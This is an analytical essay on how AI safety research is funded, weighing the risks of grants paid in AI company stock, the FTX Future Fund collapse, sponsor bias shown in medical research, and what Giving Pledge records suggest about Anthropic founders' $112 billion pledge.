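Suppose a fictional research group called Plumb wins a three-year award worth $3 million when a company's stock is at $100. Plumb has five researchers, who each cost $200,000 a year. The funder could promise $1 million a year in cash or 10,000 shares a year, which Plumb would sell immediately. After the first payment, the stock falls to $50 and stays there.

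| Year | Share price | Award fixed in dollars | Award paid in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $50 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 3 | $50 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Total | | $3 million | $2 million |

With the share award, Plumb loses a third of its expected income and can pay for only two and a half researchers from the second year. If the stock had doubled, Plumb would have received $5 million, but a small group can't safely hire on that chance. Plumb could avoid the risk by asking for all 30,000 shares at the start and selling them immediately.

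The dollar award protects Plumb only as long as the funder can pay. Suppose the funder started with 500,000 shares and made the same dollar promise to ten groups. It sells 100,000 shares to make the first year's payments. After the price halves, its remaining 400,000 shares are worth $20 million, exactly what it still owes. Every group gets its money, but the funder has nothing left to renew the awards. If the price had stayed at $100, the funder would have had $20 million left, enough for two more years of payments.

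A fall this large is quite possible. Anthropic's shares fell 27% in four trading days, from an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to a close of $81.91 on 24 November, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). By early December they were back above the $83 offer price.

In the same example, Plumb is still owed 20,000 shares after the first year. If it published a report that cut the share price from $100 to $99, it would lose $20,000, which is far less than losing a $3 million renewal. So a group's independence probably depends less on whether a grant comes in cash or shares than on who decides on the next grant.

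### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the best-known case of concentration risk in AI safety funding. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started it in February 2022 and hoped to give away $100 million to $1 billion that year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX ran out of money in early November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

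Some groups had to give back money they had received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's representatives recover gifts the company made while insolvent or as part of a fraud, generally within the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state laws can reach further back. A charity that knew nothing about the fraud has a weak defense because it gave nothing of value in return. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for many effective altruism projects, agreed in 2023 to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

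A fall in Anthropic's or OpenAI's share price would not by itself let anyone reclaim a grant. A founder who gives away shares while solvent has made a valid gift, even if the founder's remaining shares later become worthless. Gifts from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could be at greater risk of being reclaimed, since the company owns the fund. If Anthropic made a large gift while insolvent, its creditors might try to recover it.

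FTX is much weaker evidence about scrutiny, because few of the fund's grantees were in a position to expose their donor. They mostly worked on AI, pandemics and similar risks, not on cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Companies owned by foundations

Northern Europe has many companies owned by foundations, so researchers can study how such owners behave. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) used Danish data and found that foundations kept their shares for longer than other controlling owners. Their companies also replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* says foundation-owned companies live five times longer than other types.

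Part of that gap may come from which companies have foundations, since a founder has little reason to set one up for a business that is about to fail. Thomsen and colleagues also define an industrial foundation as one whose main goal is to preserve a company. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, which could require it to act against OpenAI's commercial interests, and an owner that is good at keeping a company alive may not be good at doing that.

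*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen, is more relevant to the OpenAI Foundation's overlapping board. They compared 113 foundation-owned companies and found that those whose foundation boards were more separate from company managers performed better financially. This weakens the idea that a foundation has to share most of its directors with a company to be a good owner, though it doesn't measure tolerance of criticism.

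The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and controls about 77% of the votes. That concentration exposed it to a severe loss in value when the share price fell by about two-thirds between its peak in June 2024 and late 2025, as competition in obesity drugs grew. But the company raised its dividend from 9.40 kroner a share for 2023 to 11.40 for 2024, which brought the foundation roughly 14 billion kroner, or about $2 billion. The foundation also has large other investments, so it had little need to sell Novo Nordisk shares at a low price to pay for grants.

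A foundation that depends on AI stock would be more exposed to a low share price than one that lives on dividends. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a dividend, so their shareholders have to sell shares or borrow against them to raise cash, and a low price immediately reduces how much they can raise.

The fall also mattered to the Danish foundation, which pushed for a new board at Novo Nordisk in October 2025 because it thought the existing one had reacted too slowly to changes in the US market. Long-term owners can still care a great deal about commercial success. Dividends and share prices don't show whether researchers in Denmark hesitate to criticize the company's drugs.

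The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania ran into trouble when it tried to diversify. The trust supports a school for children from poor families and controls the chocolate company Hershey. In 2002 more than half of its wealth was in Hershey stock. When its plan to sell the company became public that July, residents feared for local jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court order to stop the sale. In September the trustees gave up and turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

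The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that, after adjusting for the wider market, Hershey's stock rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it. They put the loss to all shareholders at about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. A state official responsible for protecting the charity had made it keep a risky investment.

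The OpenAI Foundation should be able to diversify more easily because it can sell ordinary shares and keep the special stock that gives it control. Politicians may still object to a very large sale. California has shown an interest in where OpenAI is based, and state officials might worry that selling shares would weaken the company or its ties to the state.

### What medical research suggests about sponsors

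Medicine offers the best evidence on whether funding affects findings, because clinical trial reports usually name their sponsors and cover similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

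Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would too, and the same baseline for favorable conclusions would give about 80. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

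The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias may therefore come from choices that the standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative, leaving a study unpublished or describing an ordinary result generously.

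Findings on narrower topics are more mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials that companies funded alone with trials they funded with others. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers trials of bacteria and fibers added to infant formula. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs.

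| Studies compared | Favorable with more industry funding | Favorable with less or none |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited trials: industry alone or industry with others | 92% of 303 | 80% of 106 |
| Infant formula: industry or non-industry | 80% of 40 | 64% of 11 |
| Statins in animals: some industry funding or none | 95% of 19 | 75% of 28 |

The infant formula trials showed no statistically significant link, but 11 independent trials are too few to rule one out. Industry-funded statin experiments measured smaller benefits than independent ones, yet they reached favorable conclusions more often. That difference in conclusions was borderline and could be chance. A likely explanation for the pattern is that a company wants accurate numbers when choosing which drug to test in people, because a failed human trial is expensive, but also wants the published article to sound encouraging.

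AI companies have similar reasons to want accurate tests for internal use and flattering ones for the public. A large stockholder might pay for research that finds dangerous flaws, but prefer that the company fix them without publicizing them.

Still, the comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company that sponsors a trial usually owns the product and often designs the study. An Anthropic employee who gives to a safety group is one donor among many, may disagree with management and doesn't design the research, so I expect the donation to affect any particular result less than a drug company's sponsorship would. The OpenAI Foundation is more like a drug company, because it controls the business whose models its grantees might test.

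The effect on which topics get studied may be larger. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found ties to industry in half of the prominent papers it examined, and those papers leaned toward particular topics. It could not establish whether companies had changed what scientists wanted to study or had picked scientists who already shared their interests, but some questions get less attention in either case.

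### The case for taking the money

People who own AI stock can fund critics of AI companies, and some have. Coefficient's grantees have publicly graded AI companies on safety and signed an open letter defending employees' right to warn about risks. One member of its AI staff has called the companies' safety precautions inadequate. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Grantees may still have held back other criticism, but there is no way to list the reports they decided not to write.

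The prospect of Anthropic money hasn't silenced everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). On the day Anthropic went public, Jacob Coxon, who had quit its research staff in September, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. But these critics spoke before most of the money could arrive. A better test would be whether similar groups are growing and still as outspoken in 2029.

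Another defense is that long-term owners gain from safety. A shareholder who plans to hold AI stock for 20 years has good reason to want to know about a flaw that could ruin the company in 10. Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership can help companies pursue social goals, but only with good leadership and governance.

That reasoning works only for harm that the company would have to pay for. Suppose a foundation has $100 billion of stock in a company that is about to release a risky model. There is a 99% chance the release raises the value of the stock by 5%, and a 1% chance it causes a disaster that makes the stock worthless and does $1 trillion of damage to other people. On average, the foundation gains about $4 billion and other people lose $10 billion. A foundation that considered only the value of its stock would approve the release,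 no matter how long it planned to hold the shares.

The strongest reply is that no other source of money is as large. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which range from vaccines to animal welfare. The Alignment Project, a UK-led research fund, has £27 million. Berger says infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

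Even biased funding could pay for more criticism overall. Suppose independent donors give $100 million a year to AI safety and spend 20% of it on work that could seriously hurt the companies. Stockholders then add $900 million but spend only 5% of it on such work. Funding for critical work rises from $20 million to $65 million, but its share of all safety funding falls from 20% to 6.5%. Lawmakers who ask ten safety experts for advice might then hear from fewer critics than before.

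This seems to justify accepting the money, but not letting stockholders choose all of the recipients. Governments and foundations without large AI holdings could fund much of the most critical work, because it needs far less than $40 billion a year.

### Ways to protect critical work

A charity that sells donated stock quickly addresses concentration risk and no longer has an interest in the price. Sponsors of donor-advised funds usually do this. But the person who recommends the grants may still own a lot of stock. An early Anthropic employee who donates as much as the company will match keeps half of their stock. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion of OpenAI stock at the end of 2025, so selling enough to cover its whole $25 billion commitment would leave about $115 billion.

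Selling AI stock doesn't affect personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its work in global health and animal welfare supports that claim. A grantee that wants to criticize Anthropic may still consider these ties.

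An endowment gives a group more freedom than a renewable grant, because the donor can't punish it by refusing to renew. To spend $5 million a year indefinitely, a group withdrawing 4% a year would need $125 million in diversified investments. Ten years of the same spending would take at most $50 million up front, which makes more sense for donors who think the most important decisions about AI will come within a decade. In either case, the donor gives up the power to stop paying for bad research, so endowments suit groups with a good record better than new ones.

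Pooled funds can do more for new groups. Donors to such a fund would commit money for several years, the fund would sell any shares as soon as it received them, and a committee whose members own no AI stock would choose the grants. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that nonprofits and universities are well placed to try new methods and train newcomers, which the big AI companies don't focus on. The committee would still have to raise more money eventually, and would know which reports had annoyed its donors. Limiting each donor's contribution to, say, 10% of the budget would make it easier for the committee to ignore that annoyance.

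The trials in the table with mixed funding had fewer favorable results than those that companies paid for alone, which fits the idea that extra funders help. This is only weak evidence, because companies may fully fund the trials they are most confident about.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In the social media research, only about one in five papers disclosed ties to industry, although half had them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. Asterisk does better by telling readers at the end of its conversation with Berger that Coefficient funds the magazine. But readers would also need to know how much of Coefficient's money comes from AI stock. Similarly, a safety group should say what portion of its budget comes from AI stockholders and whether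 any of them saw a report before publication.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that journalists should routinely ask scientists about industry funding, and that registering studies in advance would help reveal how much industry research goes unpublished. AI evaluators could likewise register each test before running it. If a group registered 20 tests of one company's models and published only the 12 with reassuring results, outsiders could ask about the other eight.

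If a group never proposes a study because it expects the funder to say no, a register can't show that. To get those proposals, a funder would have to ask for them. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could set aside a fixed sum for research on binding limits for AI companies, including OpenAI, and let people with no stake in any of those companies choose who receives it.

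## What does the record of billionaire giving pledges predict?

Before Anthropic's founders promised away most of their fortunes without naming a recipient, other very rich people had made similar promises through the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American.

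Signers join the Giving Pledge by publishing a letter. *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) describes the promise as a moral commitment, not a contract. Courts could rarely enforce a promise this vague. The organization doesn't track what its signers give, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

### What the signers have given

The most thorough attempt is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for Policy Studies, a research center that favors taxing large fortunes. It covers two groups of American signers: the 57 who joined in 2010, and the 22 who had died, whatever year they joined. The researchers took each signer's wealth from *Forbes* and added up known gifts from foundation tax returns, press reports and lists of large donations. They divided the gifts by the sum of the gifts and the remaining wealth.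 Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62%.

| | 2010 signers still alive and still billionaires | Signers who have died |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 32 | 22 |
| Gave at least half | 1 (the Arnolds) | 8 |
| Average portion given | 17.8% | 43% |

The result for living signers is less damning than it looks. Signers may give by will, so someone who has given 18% hasn't broken the pledge yet. The 32 also exclude 11 living signers from 2010 who are no longer billionaires, seven of them largely because of their giving. David and Barbara Green, for example, gave away ownership of their craft chain, Hobby Lobby. Some of these seven may well have given away more than half their wealth. The headline on Lutz's article, that only 9 of 256 signers followed through, is misleading because the study calculated results for only 54 of them.

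Signers who have died are a better test, and only eight of those 22 kept the pledge, which is a poor result. According to the study, another 13 fell short, which leaves one unaccounted for. Some estates are still being settled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion after giving away $2 billion. Almost $1 billion more went to his foundation after his death, and Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that his estate paid out a further $3.1 billion seven years after he died. That makes about $6 billion at most, well under half of his fortune.

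Others had less left to give than their letters implied. David Rockefeller planned to leave most of his wealth to charity, but most of his $3.3 billion estate was in trusts for his children. Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation safety, had moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs before he died.

Most living signers have also grown richer faster than they have given. The combined wealth of the 32 billionaires rose 283% between 2010 and 2025 (166% after inflation), or about 9.4% a year before inflation, even after their giving. Those who had not yet met the pledge to give away half their wealth would have had to give another $367 billion to meet it immediately.

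Much of what they did give has not reached working charities. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signers gave $206 billion, of which $164 billion (80%) went to private foundations and at least $5 billion to donor-advised funds. More than half of the total came from Buffett and the Gateses. Foundations set up by the living signers held $120 billion in 2023. Their median payout that year was 9.2%, well above the legal minimum, but most of the money stayed invested. Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he expects to see "huge amounts of money parked in family-controlled foundations."

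A signer can keep the pledge even if most of the money stays in a foundation. The hotel heir Barron Hilton gave away 77% of his wealth, mostly to a foundation his father had started. In 2023 the foundation held $7.1 billion and made $280 million in grants, or about 4% of its assets.

### What the Giving Pledge says in reply

The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the study used incomplete data and left out important kinds of giving, "such as gifts made to foundations and other intermediaries". The first complaint is fair, as Collins and colleagues concede, because donor-advised funds don't reveal their donors, LLCs disclose only what they choose to, and some signers give anonymously.

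The second complaint doesn't apply to the study's main figures, which count gifts to foundations. The Arnolds gave mostly to their own foundation, and Hilton's pledge would have failed without his gifts to his father's foundation. If the study had counted only money that reached working charities, the results would have been much worse.

A better objection is that the formula values a gift on the day the donor made it, but values the remaining wealth at today's prices. Someone who owned only shares, gave away half of them in 2010 and saw the rest rise tenfold would score about 9% rather than 50%.

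More recent figures are consistent with the study. Fortune (2025) reported that about a quarter of signers had known donations of less than $1 million over the previous ten years. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that French Gates said "No" when asked whether signers had given enough. It also notes that the investor George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune without signing the pledge.

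### Five donors and five methods

Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, is the only signer in the study who gave away everything while alive. He had transferred most of his wealth to his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, long before the Giving Pledge existed. The foundation began winding down in 2012 and closed in 2020, after paying out about $8 billion.

In 2006 Buffett set aside Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $36 billion, or 83% of his wealth, and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining balance each year. The foundation had to spend each year's gift by the following year, on top of the usual 5% minimum, so the gifts could not accumulate there. Buffett (2010) promised more than 99% of his wealth in *My Philanthropic Pledge*.

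Buffett's score also depends heavily on the formula. By 2024 he had given about $55 billion and still had $162 billion, for a score of 25%. But 19 yearly gifts of 5% would have given away about 62% of the shares he set aside (1 − 0.95^19), or roughly half of everything he owned in 2006. He has kept to his schedule, but his remaining stock has risen in value. After he dies, the rest will go to a charitable trust run by his three children. He tells them that "it is theirs and it's their responsibility to get it done well", according to Pringle (2026), in *Even before he was wealthy, Warren Buffett planned to give away*.

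Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged 99% of their Facebook shares in 2015. They do most of their giving through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which, like Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, is an LLC. By 2025 they had given an estimated $9.8 billion and their fortune was $173 billion, which gives them a score of about 5%. According to Collins and colleagues, the LLC sharply shifted its grants away from racial justice and similar causes at about the time Zuckerberg's company, Meta, dropped its diversity programs, and former grantees lost their funding.

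Elon Musk, who signed in 2012, made an early and irrevocable gift of $5.7 billion in Tesla shares to his foundation in 2021. Very little of the foundation's money has gone to charities he doesn't control. According to *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026), it gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. More than $310 million of that went to a nonprofit Musk set up to run a school in Texas, and another $20 million went to a donor-advised fund he advises. The foundation's assets grew by more than $1 billion, to about $16 billion. It has three directors and almost no staff, and Musk reported working for it about an hour a week.

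Even the school's nonprofit has spent little of what it received. In the year to June 2025 it received Tesla shares worth $407.3 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579, according to Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026). The Musk Foundation's website is only 33 words long but lists AI safety among the causes the foundation supports, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article in *The Economist*.

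MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has moved much faster. She received $38 billion in their 2019 divorce and has since given away $26 billion, according to *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'* (Lake, 2026). Like Zuckerberg and Chan, she uses an LLC and has no deadline, but she makes large unrestricted gifts directly to working charities.

### OpenAI's first billion

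OpenAI itself is the closest precedent. When it started as a nonprofit in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had "committed $1 billion". The funders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI did not say how much each had promised or when they would pay, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

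The $1 billion figure came from Musk. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He told them he would cover whatever the others didn't provide. The figure was also partly a recruiting message. In another email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

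The nonprofit received $137 million in cash, about 14% of the announced sum. OpenAI says less than a third of that cash came from Musk. The nonprofit also received at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Microsoft and Google, and $1.8 million from Amazon. Together, these contributions came to about 24% of the announced sum. If Musk had covered the rest, as he had offered, he would have paid roughly $760 million more.

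The donors have a partial defense. Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his work at Tesla (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The following year OpenAI moved its work into a for-profit company, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, Fortune reports. By then the nonprofit had little use for donations. Even the full $1 billion was only a tenth of what OpenAI's leaders thought they needed to build AGI. But a charity that had budgeted around the announcement would still have received only about a quarter of what it expected, mostly from people who sincerely supported its work at the time.

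### What the kept pledges have in common

Four things seem to help: an early transfer that the donor can't undo, a deadline, a named organization to receive the money, and enough staff to spend it.

| Pledge | Early irrevocable transfer | Deadline | Named organization | Staff to spend it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeney | Yes | Yes, once the wind-down began | Yes | Yes | All $8 billion spent by 2020 |
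| Buffett | Some every year | Yearly gifts | Yes | Yes, at the Gates Foundation | About half of his 2006 wealth given, counted in shares |
| Zuckerberg and Chan | No, mostly an LLC | No | Yes, their own LLC | Yes | About 5% given |
| Musk | Yes, in part | No | Yes, his own foundation | Almost none | Most grants go to his own projects |
| OpenAI's 2015 funders | No | No | Yes | Yes | 14% received in cash |

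No single feature of a pledge is enough to ensure that the money reaches charities. Musk's transfer was irrevocable, but his foundation has almost no staff to distribute it. Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature through a named fund with a 2030 deadline. The fund had paid out more than $2.4 billion by the spring of 2026 (Lake, *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change*) and was still only about a quarter of the way to its goal in December (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). To finish on time, it would have to spend about $1.9 billion a year. Because the pledge has a deadline, outsiders can at least see that the fund is behind.

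These few famous cases also can't show whether early transfers and deadlines cause faster giving. Donors who are determined to give quickly tend to choose both, so their determination may matter more than the method. Scott has given more than almost anyone, without a deadline or a traditional foundation.

### A range for the founders' $112 billion

The Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price. The amount that might reach AI safety groups within ten years depends on the product of three fractions: how much of the pledged stock the founders irrevocably transfer by late 2036, how much of that reaches working charities by then, and how much of those payments goes to AI safety. All the percentages below are assumptions, and the last row of percentages is little more than a guess.

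| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed portion of pledged shares transferred | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Assumed portion of those gifts paid to working charities | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Assumed portion of payments going to AI safety | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Paid to working charities of all kinds | $9.8 billion | $34 billion | $81 billion |
| Paid to AI safety | $0.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $24 billion |

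The low figure for transfers is based on the giving record of the Giving Pledge's living signers. After 15 years they had given 17.8% of their wealth, about 36% of the half they promised. The high figure assumes that nearly all the founders keep their pledges.

The payment figures depend on how fast foundations and donor-advised funds pay out. The median donor-advised fund pays out 9% a year, according to a national study cited by Bridgespan (2024). If the founders transferred everything at the start and their funds paid out 9% of the balance each year, 61% would reach charities in ten years (1 − 0.91^10). If they spread the transfers evenly over the decade, about 38% would, because later gifts would have less time to be paid out. The middle figure of 50% is between these two results. The low figure is close to the result of a 5% annual payout with evenly spread transfers, and the high figure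 would require an immediate transfer and a payout of about 15% a year.

The third assumption matters most, but past pledges offer almost no help with it because the founders have not named any causes. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | AI safety receives, at the low value | AI safety receives, at the high value | High divided by low |
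|---|---|---|---|
| Shares transferred | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 2.6 |
| Gifts paid within ten years | $1.7 billion | $5.4 billion | 3.2 |
| Payments going to AI safety | $0.7 billion | $10 billion | 15 |

So the founders' choice of causes matters more to AI safety groups than whether they keep their pledges. If the founders transferred every share and their funds paid out everything within ten years, but only 2% went to AI safety, the field would get $2.2 billion, less than in the middle case.

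A single founder could change the result, because each founder's pledge is about $16 billion, or a seventh of the total. If all seven paid at the same rate, and one gave only to AI safety while the other six gave it nothing, AI safety would receive 14% of the money. The three assumptions are also probably linked. A founder who thinks advanced AI is dangerous and close has reasons to fund safety work and to pay quickly, so the high case is more likely than it would be if the assumptions were independent.

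The dollar figures in the tables also rise and fall in proportion to the share price. They would be about 38% higher at the 4 December price of $114.44, and half as large if the stock fell to half the offer price. The range is based on a constant price for ten years, but the price will change. The study of the Giving Pledge left out Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the organization removed from its list after his arrest, so its averages don't include the best-known signer whose fortune disappeared.

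### Why the founders may do better or worse

Anthropic's founders have some advantages over the typical signer. They pledged a percentage of their shares, so a rising price makes the gift bigger without making the pledge harder to meet. They don't need the stock to keep control of the company, and once the lockup ends they can donate it or sell it on a public market. They also made the pledge together, which may make it more embarrassing for any one of them to back out.

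They may also feel more urgency than the 2010 signers, many of whom could reasonably expect their causes to need money just as much in 30 years. Someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years has less reason to wait. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, though that is only about 0.3% of what the seven have pledged.

The comparison with Feeney and Buffett is less encouraging, because the founders have announced no deadline, no organization to receive most of the shares and no staff to choose grants. They are also running one of the world's most valuable companies, which leaves little time for philanthropy. Musk's hour a week is extreme, but a busy founder without staff could easily leave most of the money in a fund for years.

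Age may also slow the founders' giving. Most are in their thirties and forties, and someone who expects to live another 40 years can put off giving for decades without deciding to break the pledge. Annual limits on tax deductions also favor spreading gifts over many years. The 80% target is much higher than the Giving Pledge's 50%, so a founder could give more generously than nearly all of its signers and still fall short.

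The first useful evidence should arrive in 2027, when the lockup on the founders' shares ends. If several founders hire grantmakers and move a large part of their stock into foundations or funds that year, the middle assumption for transfers will look too low. If the founders move almost nothing by the end of 2028, the record of the living signers will be the better guide.
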